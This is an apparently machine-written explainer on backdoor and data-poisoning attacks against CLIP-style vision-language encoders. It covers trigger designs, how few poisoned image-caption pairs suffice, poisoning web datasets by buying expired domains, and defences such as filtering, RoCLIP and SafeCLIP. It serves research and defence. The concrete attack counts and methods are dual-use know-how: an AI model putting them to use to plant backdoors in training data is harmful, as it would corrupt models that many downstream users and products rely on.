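# Backdoors in CLIP-style vision-language encoders: what survives zero-shot use, linear probing and fine-tuning

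## What is a backdoor in a CLIP-style encoder, and how is its survival measured?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned association that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain trigger, and behave normally otherwise. In image models, the trigger is a visual pattern, such as a small patch in one corner or a faint overlay across the whole image. Tests on ordinary photographs give normal results because the photographs lack this pattern.

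CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of OpenAI models that learn to match images with text. Older image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues instead trained CLIP on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Nobody checks that many pairs by hand, so someone who posts images with false captions online has some chance of getting them into the training data.

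Engineers build CLIP into larger systems, usually as a frozen encoder, meaning they don't change its weights. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists vision-language models and image retrieval among the typical cases. Others train it further for their own tasks. A single backdoored encoder can therefore end up in many products, and whether the backdoor still works in each one depends on what its builders did to the encoder.

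### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length, so images and text become points in one shared space. Training places each image close to its own caption in that space.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. A batch allows $N \times N$ pairings of an image with a caption, of which only $N$ are real. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

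$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

Here $I_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image in the batch and $T_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th caption, both scaled to length one. Their inner product $\langle I_j,T_k\rangle$ is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its weights.

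The first sum measures how much probability each image's correct caption receives among all $N$ captions. The second does the same for each caption's correct image among all $N$ images, so the loss is called symmetric. The temperature controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01. A lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by about 4 at a temperature of 0.07 and by about 22,000 at 0.01.

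### Four ways to use the encoder

Zero-shot classification requires no further training. The user writes each class name into a sentence such as "a photo of a banana", the text encoder embeds the sentences, and an image gets the label whose sentence embedding is closest to its own. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier. Each class's score is the inner product of the image embedding and a fixed vector from the text encoder.

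A linear probe has nearly the same form as a zero-shot classifier. The image encoder's weights stay fixed, but the user trains a new linear classifier on its outputs, so the class vectors are learned from labelled photographs instead of computed by the text encoder. Two classifiers can therefore respond differently to the trigger even if they share the same backdoored image encoder.

Supervised fine-tuning also changes the image encoder, using labelled images and an ordinary classification loss. As with linear probing, the text encoder plays no part in the final label. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes to fine-tuning when they assessed CLIP, arguing that fine-tuning adapts the representation to each dataset and can mask failures of pretraining. The same reasoning applies to backdoors, because a probe leaves the backdoor in the encoder and tests whether it affects a new classifier,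 while fine-tuning may remove it.

Contrastive fine-tuning trains both encoders further on image-caption pairs with CLIP's own loss. The result is still a CLIP model that classifies images by comparing them with sentences. CleanCLIP, an often-discussed cleaning method, is a variant that adds losses comparing images with images and texts with texts.

| Regime | Weights that change | Does the text encoder still decide the label? |
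|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | None | Yes |
| Linear probe | Only those of the new linear classifier | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Image encoder and classifier | No |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | Image encoder and text encoder | Yes |

The two kinds of fine-tuning also tend to use different learning rates. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), whose set-up many later papers copy, used 50,000 labelled images and a learning rate of 0.0001 for supervised fine-tuning, and 100,000 clean pairs and a rate of 0.00001 for contrastive fine-tuning. Because the learning rate scales each update to the weights, this tenfold difference means that a comparison of the two kinds of fine-tuning partly reflects how far the weights moved.

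### Making a poisoned pair

The attacker picks a target label, which is "banana" in most of these studies. They add the same trigger to a set of unrelated photographs, such as one of a dog on a lawn, and replace each caption with one that names the target, such as "a photo of a banana". During training, the loss falls whenever one of these images moves closer to its banana caption. The photographs have little in common apart from the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trigger with the banana captions.

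*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of such attacks on image-text models, points out that training can bring an image and a caption together by moving either one's embedding. If training moves only the caption's embedding, the attack fails because the image encoder is left uncorrupted. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired their triggered images with many different captions, which they found by searching the training data for the target word. Changing the image encoder's response to one trigger is then easier than changing the embedding of every caption.

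Later work supports this account of where the backdoor is located. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced the attack on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder (a transformer network), then replaced its two encoders, one at a time, with clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder gave the target label to 99.99% of triggered images. The clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder did so for 9.94%, practically the same as a fully clean model.

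Bansal and colleagues found that adding the trigger to an image moved its embedding much further in a backdoored CLIP model than in a clean one. Their model had a ResNet-50 image encoder (a convolutional network), and they trained it on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about three million web image-caption pairs, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among them. They measured distance as 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 2 for embeddings at right angles. The average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy was 1.62 in the backdoored model and 0.4 in a clean model.

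The triggered images clustered together about 1.5 away from real photographs of bananas, so the encoder did not represent them the way it represents photographs of bananas. They were closer to the banana sentence than to any other class sentence, which is enough for zero-shot classification to label them as bananas. A classifier that takes its class vectors from photographs might draw the boundary in a different place.

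### The standard triggers

Four triggers recur in the experiments, and all of them come from earlier work on ordinary classifiers.

The oldest kind of trigger is the patch, which researchers call BadNet after the paper *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In one of the paper's demonstrations, a road-sign recogniser classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. For CLIP, Carlini and Terzis overlaid a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard on 224-by-224-pixel images, covering about half a percent of the area. Bansal and colleagues used a patch of the same size, filled with random noise and placed at a random spot in each image.

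The Blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) defined it in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* as a weighted average, $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the image, $k$ the pattern and $\alpha$ the strength of the overlay. Their patterns included a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random pixels. They noted that an attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training data, where a person might notice the pattern, and raise $\alpha$ when using the backdoor. In the CleanCLIP experiments, the pattern is random noise and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

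WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image slightly with a smooth warping field instead of adding a pattern, and people are bad at spotting the change. Nguyen and Tran found that networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added a "noise mode" to training to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues left that mode out, so their CLIP models may well have learned the artefacts from WaNet images.

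These three attacks give the image a false caption, which is called dirty-label poisoning; in clean-label poisoning, the label stays true. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats these as the two dominant families. The fourth standard attack, the label-consistent attack, is clean-label. It goes back to *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) by Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, who worried that blatantly mislabelled images would expose the attacker. In their version, the attacker also alters the images to make them harder to classify, so that the model relies on the trigger.

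In the simpler CLIP version of the label-consistent attack, Bansal and colleagues added a patch much like the BadNet one to images whose captions already contained "banana", and changed nothing else. The true captions help hide the poison. When the team ran a filter that flags poorly matched images and captions, it caught 64.66% of the 1,500 BadNet images but only 3 of the 1,500 label-consistent ones.

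### What the attacker controls

Targeted poisoning is the simplest attack and involves no trigger. To get one particular image misclassified, the attacker adds it to the training data, repeatedly if necessary, with captions that name the wrong class. Carlini and Terzis studied both this attack and backdoors, which are easy to confuse because both have a "success rate". For targeted poisoning, they trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified the chosen image, whereas a backdoor's success rate is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds.

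A model is poisoned from scratch when the false pairs are in its data throughout pretraining. The attacker here is weak because they can only add a small number of pairs to a dataset that someone else will collect. They control neither the training nor what later users do with the model. Carlini and Terzis assumed this kind of attacker, and the main CleanCLIP experiments use the same assumption, with 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M and 64 passes over the data.

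In checkpoint poisoning, the attacker downloads a clean, already trained model, trains it briefly on data that include poisoned pairs, and puts the altered copy back on the web. Gu and colleagues described this danger in 2017 for users who adapt models from online repositories. Bansal and colleagues carried out the attack on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, training it for five passes over 500,000 CC3M pairs, of which 1,500 carried the BadNet trigger, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Academic groups can use this method to test backdoors in a model that has learned from 400 million pairs, which they could not afford to pretrain themselves.

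The strongest attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) altered CLIP's image encoder by training it for 200 passes on CIFAR-10 images with a custom objective. In *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the attacker optimises the trigger and adds loss terms meant to keep the backdoor in place when someone later fine-tunes the model. A checkpoint poisoner also runs the training but keeps CLIP's ordinary loss and tampers only with the data, so the outcome reflects CLIP more and the attacker's engineering less.

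### Measuring whether the backdoor is still there

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. A backdoor survives a treatment such as fine-tuning to the extent that ASR stays high afterwards.

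The usual test uses ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If the target is "banana", the tester sets aside the 50 banana photographs and adds the trigger to the other 49,950. If the model then classifies 49,920 of them as "banana", the attack success rate (ASR) is 49,920 / 49,950, or 99.94%. Bansal and colleagues report this rate for the BadNet trigger under zero-shot use, in a ResNet-50 model trained from scratch on data that included 1,500 poisoned pairs.

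Clean accuracy must be reported alongside attack success rate (ASR), because a treatment that ruins the model will usually lower ASR too. What clean accuracy measures depends on the regime. In zero-shot use it measures the original model, and CLIP models trained on CC3M alone reach only about 19% on ImageNet, against 59.6% for OpenAI's ResNet-50. After a linear probe or supervised fine-tuning, it measures a new classifier that has learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, so a rise from the zero-shot figure is weak evidence of the original model's quality.

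In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report ASR both with and without the target-class images. Their conventional rate covers all triggered images. Their stricter "flip rate" leaves out true members of the target class and counts an image only if the model did not already give it the target label without the trigger. The choice hardly matters on ImageNet, where the target class, banana, makes up one image in a thousand.

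With few classes, the choice of count can decide the result. One of their tests uses Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour. An older attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 57.02% there by the conventional count and 1.89% by the strict one. The floor of about 10% in the CIFAR-10 encoder swaps probably also comes from the counting method, since a tenth of those images already belong to the target class.

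ASR is also defined only when the target is one of the possible answers. *CorruptEncoder* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states this condition for its attack, which applies to any downstream classifier whose classes include the target. In zero-shot use, the tester can always add "banana" to the list of sentences. A trained classifier has a fixed list of classes, so one that reads house numbers can answer only with digits. Its ASR for "banana" is undefined, and reporting it as zero would suggest that the classifier had been tested and found safe. Xiang and colleagues mark such cases "N.E." in their tables for this reason.

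The trigger may still cause errors in such a classifier. The simplest of several ways to report them is the overall misclassification rate, the share of triggered images that get any wrong label. Gu and colleagues used a similar measure in 2017, when they retrained a backdoored network for American road signs on Swedish ones and found that it performed 25% worse on average with the trigger present.

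This measure also counts ordinary mistakes. Liang and colleagues use it for linear probes on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where their classifiers classify only about 60% of clean images correctly. The misclassification rate of 86.92% for the BadNet trigger therefore has to be compared with an error rate of about 41% without the trigger. SSBA, another attack in the same comparison, scored 34.72%, which is below that classifier's ordinary error rate of about 40% and so gives no sign of a working backdoor.

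Liang and colleagues also report dominant ASR, the share of triggered images that receive the most common prediction. This helps distinguish a backdoor, which should send its images to one class, from ordinary errors, which spread across classes. Their lowest value on SVHN is 5.92%. The most common of ten possible answers must account for at least 10% of images, so they evidently counted only wrong answers. The figure for BadNet is 61.55%.

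When the label list contains a broader relative of the target, ASR-Proxy counts predictions in that group instead. This can be very misleading. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, the stand-in appears to be "dog", and 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs, so a clean model would score around two-thirds if dog pictures stay in the count. All thirteen attacks in the comparison score between 55% and 73%, and the table gives no score for the clean model.

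Another measure, Carlini and Terzis's backdoor z-score, needs no labels. It takes the average similarity between the embeddings of two triggered images, subtracts the average for two natural images, and divides the difference by the spread of the natural similarities. In a ResNet-50 model trained on CC3M with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, the average similarity was 0.78 for triggered images and about 0.1 for natural ones. Carlini and Terzis adopted the score to save computing time, since it varies much less than ASR from one trained model to the next. A high score means that the encoder still embeds triggered images close together, but the label they receive depends on the classifier applied to the embeddings.

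## How few poisoned image-caption pairs are enough?

For a small patch trigger, a few hundred poisoned pairs among three million can backdoor a ResNet-50 CLIP model, and one team succeeded with 75. Targeted poisoning, which only has to change the label of one chosen image, has worked with three pairs. These counts are for models trained from scratch on poisoned data and tested zero-shot, before fine-tuning. They vary with the trigger, captions, model and training recipe.

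### The first counts

Carlini and Terzis published the first counts in 2021. They trained models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on two collections of captioned web images, CC3M and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. Training ran for 30 passes over the data, in batches of 1,024 pairs.

For targeted poisoning, the researchers picked a random image and a random wrong class from ImageNet, then added between 1 and 512 copies of the image to the training data, each with a caption naming the wrong class. With three poisoned pairs in CC3M, 40% of the 32 models gave the image that wrong label. Fifteen pairs in the YFCC subset, the same 0.0001% share of the data, succeeded 20% of the time. The gap, roughly 13 successes against 6, could be partly chance. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, needed a share of 0.1%.

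A backdoor takes more pairs, presumably because it has to work on images the model has never seen. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, always placing the checkerboard patch in the upper left corner. At 0.01%, or about 300 pairs, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 50% in zero-shot use, though a linear probe on the same encoder was sometimes unaffected. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

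The captions are all real and contain the target word, and their variety makes the poisoning change the image encoder rather than the text encoder. Clean banana pairs in the dataset probably help, since they pull similar captions back towards pictures of bananas. A search for "basketball" also finds a caption about a hoop on the side of a rural home, but the attack still works because most of the captions fit.

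### Patch size, placement and model size

For their further tests, Carlini and Terzis used the backdoor z-score and trained only eight models per setting, since each CC3M model took about 100 GPU-hours. The printed formula is

$$
z=\frac{\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\,\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle-\operatorname{Mean}_{u,v}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{Var}_{u,v}\,\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}
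$$

where $u$ and $v$ are images, $f$ is the image encoder and $u\oplus b$ is image $u$ with the trigger $b$ added. An ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation instead of the variance, and the numbers suggest that Carlini and Terzis did so too. They describe the gap between the average similarities of triggered and natural images, 0.78 and about 0.1, as five standard deviations. The standard deviation must then be about 0.14 and the variance about 0.02. Dividing by the variance would give a score near 37, but the scores they quote for successful attacks are around 5.

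The best way to place the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch fixed in one corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a randomly placed one gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked better, and the trigger worked anywhere in a test image.

At a poisoning rate of 0.0025%, a 2-by-2-pixel trigger patch failed, a 4-by-4 patch began to work, and a 16-by-16 patch worked clearly better. Patches larger than that brought no further gain.

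Carlini and Terzis found that larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. At five million parameters, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. They did not have the computing budget to test larger models.

### Is it the count or the share that matters?

Poisoning a dataset ten times as large does not always take ten times as many poisoned pairs, although most papers report a poisoning rate, which suggests that it does. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed while they changed the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score hardly changed between 50,000 and three million training pairs, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack stayed strong up to one million training pairs and weakened at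 two and three million.

So the number of poisoned pairs seems to determine whether the attack succeeds, and their share of the dataset seems to matter only when it is very small. This may be because the model trains on each poisoned pair once per pass, however large the dataset is. A larger dataset only adds more clean updates between poisoned pairs, during which the model may lose part of the association.

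A small experiment also suggests that the share of poisoned pairs is not enough to predict ASR. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) put 90 pairs with a patch trigger among 100,000. This rate of 0.09% is nine times the one at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% ASR, yet the undefended model's ASR was only about 40%. The comparison is rough, since a model trained on 100,000 pairs also goes through far fewer updates and learns less overall.

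Bansal and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with 1,500 poisoned pairs in datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and three million pairs. The attack success rates were 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94%, respectively. These results are consistent with a threshold but don't show where it lies, because all three models were well past it.

### Why did later attacks do better with the same number?

Later teams got much higher success rates from similar or smaller numbers of pairs. Bansal and colleagues reached 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% by poisoning 0.01% of their data, or about 230 of the 2.3 million CC3M pairs whose links had not expired. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, instead poisoned an already trained OpenAI checkpoint and reached 92% at a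 poisoning rate of 0.05%.

| Study | Poisoned pairs | Training | Patch | Zero-shot ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | about 300 in 3 million | 30 passes, batches of 1,024 | Checkerboard, fixed corner | 50% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 in 3 million | 64 passes, batches of 128 | Noise, random place | 95.26% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 in 3 million | same | same | 98.1% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 in 3 million | same | same | 99.94% |
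| Yang and colleagues | 150 in 1 million | 24 passes, batches of 512 | Coloured squares, fixed corner | 78% |
| Huang and colleagues | about 230 in 2.3 million | 30 passes, batches of 1,024 | Black and white pixels | 100% |
| Singh and colleagues | 0.05% of the poisoning set | 5 passes, starting from OpenAI's model | Coloured stripes, random place | 92% |

The number of passes cannot explain the gap. Carlini and Terzis showed their model a poisoned pair about 9,000 times (300 pairs, 30 passes). Bansal and colleagues showed theirs one only 4,800 times, using 75 pairs, and got almost twice the success rate. Batch size alone cannot explain the gap either, because Huang and colleagues used the same batch size and number of passes as Carlini and Terzis.

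Both later teams differed from the 2021 study in two remaining ways. One is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Carlini and Terzis used stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.0002, while the later teams used AdamW at 0.0005 (Bansal) and 0.001 (Huang). AdamW rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which may help a model pick up a rare signal.

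The other difference is the captions. Bansal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from templates such as "a photo of a banana", which a zero-shot classifier also uses for the sentences it compares images with. Training therefore pulled the triggered images towards the same sentence that the classifier later used for the target label. Carlini and Terzis avoided these templates in their backdoor experiments so as not to assume that the attacker knows the test sentences. Their results fit this explanation. At 0.01%, the triggered images already sat close together, but only half of them on average received the target label, perhaps because the cluster often lay nearer to another class's sentence.

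None of these teams changed only the captions or only the optimiser, so I would not put a number on either effect.

Studies disagree on whether small attacks need a fixed patch position. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 randomly placed patches taught the model almost nothing, but Bansal and colleagues got 95.26% with the same number, also placed randomly. The need for a fixed position is evidently specific to the 2021 training recipe. However, the 95.26% comes from a single trained model, while the 50% is an average over 32. The result of Huang and colleagues is better supported, because they repeated the attack at 0.01% on two other datasets and got 100% on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, and 96.9% on RedCaps.

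The 0.05% rate reported by Singh and colleagues is a share of their poisoning set, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rates. That set usually had about 400,000 pairs, so 0.05% would be around 200 pairs if they kept that size. Those 200 pairs would equal only 0.00005% of the 400 million clean pairs the model had already learned from. Counts are therefore easier to compare across the two kinds of attack than rates.

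Other triggers generally need more poisoned pairs than a patch does. In a coarse search for the lowest rate at which each trigger worked on a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues settled on 0.1% for most triggers, ten times the rate for the patch. At that rate, the ASR was 75.9% for a Blended Hello Kitty overlay and 83.8% for WaNet. Bansal and colleagues had earlier reached 99.45% for Blended noise and 99.17% for WaNet with 1,500 pairs, half that rate. Their 64 passes over the training data and small batches may have helped, and their Blended pattern was different.

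The number of poisoned pairs needed also depends on the image encoder. With a ViT-B/16, Huang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.1% even for the patch, which reached 99.8%. WaNet reached only 12.2% at the same rate, and the clean-label patch, at 0.07%, reached 19.0%, down from 95.0% on the ResNet-50. Nearly all the low counts in the literature come from ResNet-50 models, and they may be too low for the transformers that many people now use.

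### Getting the pairs into a web-scale dataset

An attacker can poison a large image-caption dataset after its web addresses have been chosen. These datasets usually come as a list of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains expire every year. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can buy these domains and serve different images at the old addresses to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

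At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets checked for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million pairs, that is about 40,000 images. The attack is therefore cheap whether its success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. Even a newly published dataset is exposed, because collecting one takes so long. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

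People still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought several domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted at least 29 downloads of CC3M a month and at least 10 of LAION-400M. To check whether anyone had already used this attack, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no malicious case in either dataset.

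The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays fixed in the list. Carlini and colleagues therefore replaced only images whose captions already contained the target word. They simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, using ten chosen images and ten target classes. For each chosen image, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) with copies of it, then trained a ViT-B/32 model for 32 passes over the data. Six of the ten chosen images received the intended wrong label.

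This was targeted poisoning, so it does not show how many pairs a backdoor would need at that scale. It does suggest that the tiny counts from CC3M will not carry over unchanged, since three pairs gave 40% on CC3M and 1,000 gave only 60% here. But nobody tried fewer than 1,000 pairs at that scale, and the attacker in the CC3M experiment could write the captions.

The simplest protection is for the dataset's maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image does. Downloaders can then reject any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted such checks. However, these checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing by the website that hosts them. Enforcing hashes on CC3M would shrink the dataset to a third of its size. Hashes also don't stop an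 attacker who posts false pairs before the dataset's makers collect them.

### How far do filtering and robust pretraining raise the number?

If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poisoned pairs, the attacker needs to supply $1/(1-r)$ times as many to leave the same number in place. A mediocre filter therefore achieves very little. The filter Bansal and colleagues tried in 2023 missed about 530 of the 1,500 BadNet images. Since 75 had been enough in the same set-up, the ASR was unsurprisingly still 99.89%. The filter would have had to catch 95% of the poisoned images to leave only 75.

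Other defences change the training itself. RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps a changing pool of random captions. On every third pass, it pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. A triggered photograph of a dog is then likely to be paired with a caption about dogs. RoCLIP also distorts the images and captions at random. With 150 poisoned pairs in one million, it lowered the ASR from 78% to 0%. In a smaller test, the distortions alone lowered the ASR from 42.3% to 0.33%, so the caption pool may do less to stop patches than the design suggests. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.63%.

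The same team's next method, SafeCLIP, tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found that at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs become indistinguishable from clean ones after one pass of normal training. SafeCLIP therefore starts with five passes that compare images only with images and captions only with captions, followed by one pass with CLIP's own loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. Pairs whose image and caption now match well go into a "safe" set, which grows as training continues. From then on, only pairs in this set receive the normal loss. Yang and colleagues reported that SafeCLIP cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to 0% without harming accuracy.

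In 2025, Huang and colleagues retested both methods alongside their own filter, which detects poisoned images by their isolation. The filter trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, embeds every image, and measures the distance from each image to its 16th-nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048. Triggered images lie close to one another but far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 triggered images on average, so a triggered image's 16th neighbour is almost certainly a distant clean one. The version in the table below also accounts for how crowded the neighbours' own surroundings are. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest.

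| Attack on CC3M, ResNet-50 | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
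| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

Both older methods stop the patch trigger but leave other triggers partly working. The last row also contradicts the original papers, which reported 12.5% for RoCLIP and 0% for SafeCLIP against targeted poisoning. The inventors of the rival method made this comparison and do not explain the disagreement. In the patch experiment, filtering lowered zero-shot accuracy only slightly, from 17.0% without a defence to 16.2%, while RoCLIP lowered it to 12.8%.

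These results measure how well each defence copes with a given amount of poison, but they don't directly show how much more an attacker would need. For the patch, the detection figures allow an estimate. Huang and colleagues could catch 95% of the triggered images while wrongly flagging only about 0.3% of the clean ones, so by the formula above, the attacker would need 20 times as many pairs. However, adding more pairs makes the poison easier to find. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%. It became unreliable only around 10%, when triggered images begin to have one another as neighbours, and comparing each image with its 256th neighbour instead of its 16th fixed this.

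The filter is less reliable with other encoders and stealthier poison. When Huang and colleagues computed the embeddings with a ViT-B/16, a clean-label poisoned image scored higher than a clean one only about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recommend filtering with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. They also tried an attack designed to evade the filter, and it made the poison slightly easier to detect. But that attack added a term to the training loss, which an attacker who can only plant data cannot do. A more realistic attacker would vary the triggers or the images until they stopped standing out.

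The filter also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, among the highest-scoring images in the original CC3M. Probably no attacker put them there. Huang and colleagues searched for a cake-like pattern that would pull other images towards that caption. When they added it to ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 92.38% of them in their own model, and a pattern recovered in the same way succeeded on 98.92% in a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M. For comparison, they ran the same search for "great white shark" and got only 45.37% and 13.09%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake and the shark searches started from random pixels. Still, 798 repeated pairs are more than twice the number that Carlini and Terzis needed for a 50% success rate, so an accidental backdoor is quite plausible.

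## Which uses of an unchanged encoder expose the backdoor?

A backdoor planted through images works when a system runs a triggered image through the poisoned image encoder and compares the result with text. Zero-shot classification and searches for captions that match a photograph both do this. If only text passes through the poisoned model, an image trigger can't activate the backdoor. It is less certain whether the backdoor works in chatbots that accept images, because they use a different part of the encoder's output.

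### How the trigger moves an embedding

The distances that Bansal and colleagues measured between photographs and their triggered copies are easier to interpret as angles. A distance of $d$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - d/2$, so the clean model's distance of 0.4 is an angle of about 37 degrees (cosine 0.80), and the poisoned model's 1.62 is about 79 degrees (cosine 0.19).

These are averages over 500 ImageNet photographs with the Blended noise trigger. The noise alters every pixel, which is probably why the embedding moves noticeably even in a clean model. In the poisoned model, a triggered photograph is hardly more similar to its original than two unrelated photographs were in Carlini and Terzis's model, where such pairs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1.

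Triggered images also cluster together when the poisoning comes after pretraining. Singh and colleagues poisoned an OpenAI ResNet-50 using 2,000 poisoned pairs and 400,000 clean ones. The trigger was the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red letters. The triggered images formed a separate cluster in a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings designed to keep neighbours together.

The filter that Huang and colleagues built relies on the isolation of this cluster. One of the scores they tested, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image's surroundings with those of its neighbours:

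$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}
$$

Here $k\text{-dist}(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a random batch, and $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the batch is about as dense around $q$ as it is around $q$'s neighbours. Triggered images score higher because their neighbours in the batch are mostly clean images, which have other clean images nearby. When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate, the neighbour distances of triggered images fell sharply, while those of clean images hardly changed.

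In Bansal and colleagues' model, triggered images are a distance of about 1.5 from real photographs of bananas, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.25. Given a triggered image, a system that searches for similar photographs might therefore return photographs of something other than bananas, even though a system that compares images with sentences labels it "banana".

### Which parts of the network carry the backdoor?

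In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can split the final embedding into contributions from individual components. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention heads, which move information between parts of the image, and for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each part separately.

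Researchers found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads, especially in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer keep their normal roles, such as representing colour or location, so a triggered embedding may still contain some information about the original image.

He and colleagues also used these findings to build defences that work while the model is in use. One repairs the output of affected heads, and another rejects images that affect too many heads. The difference between patches and overlays suggests that a repair aimed only at attention heads would work less well against a Blended trigger.

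### Swapping the encoders

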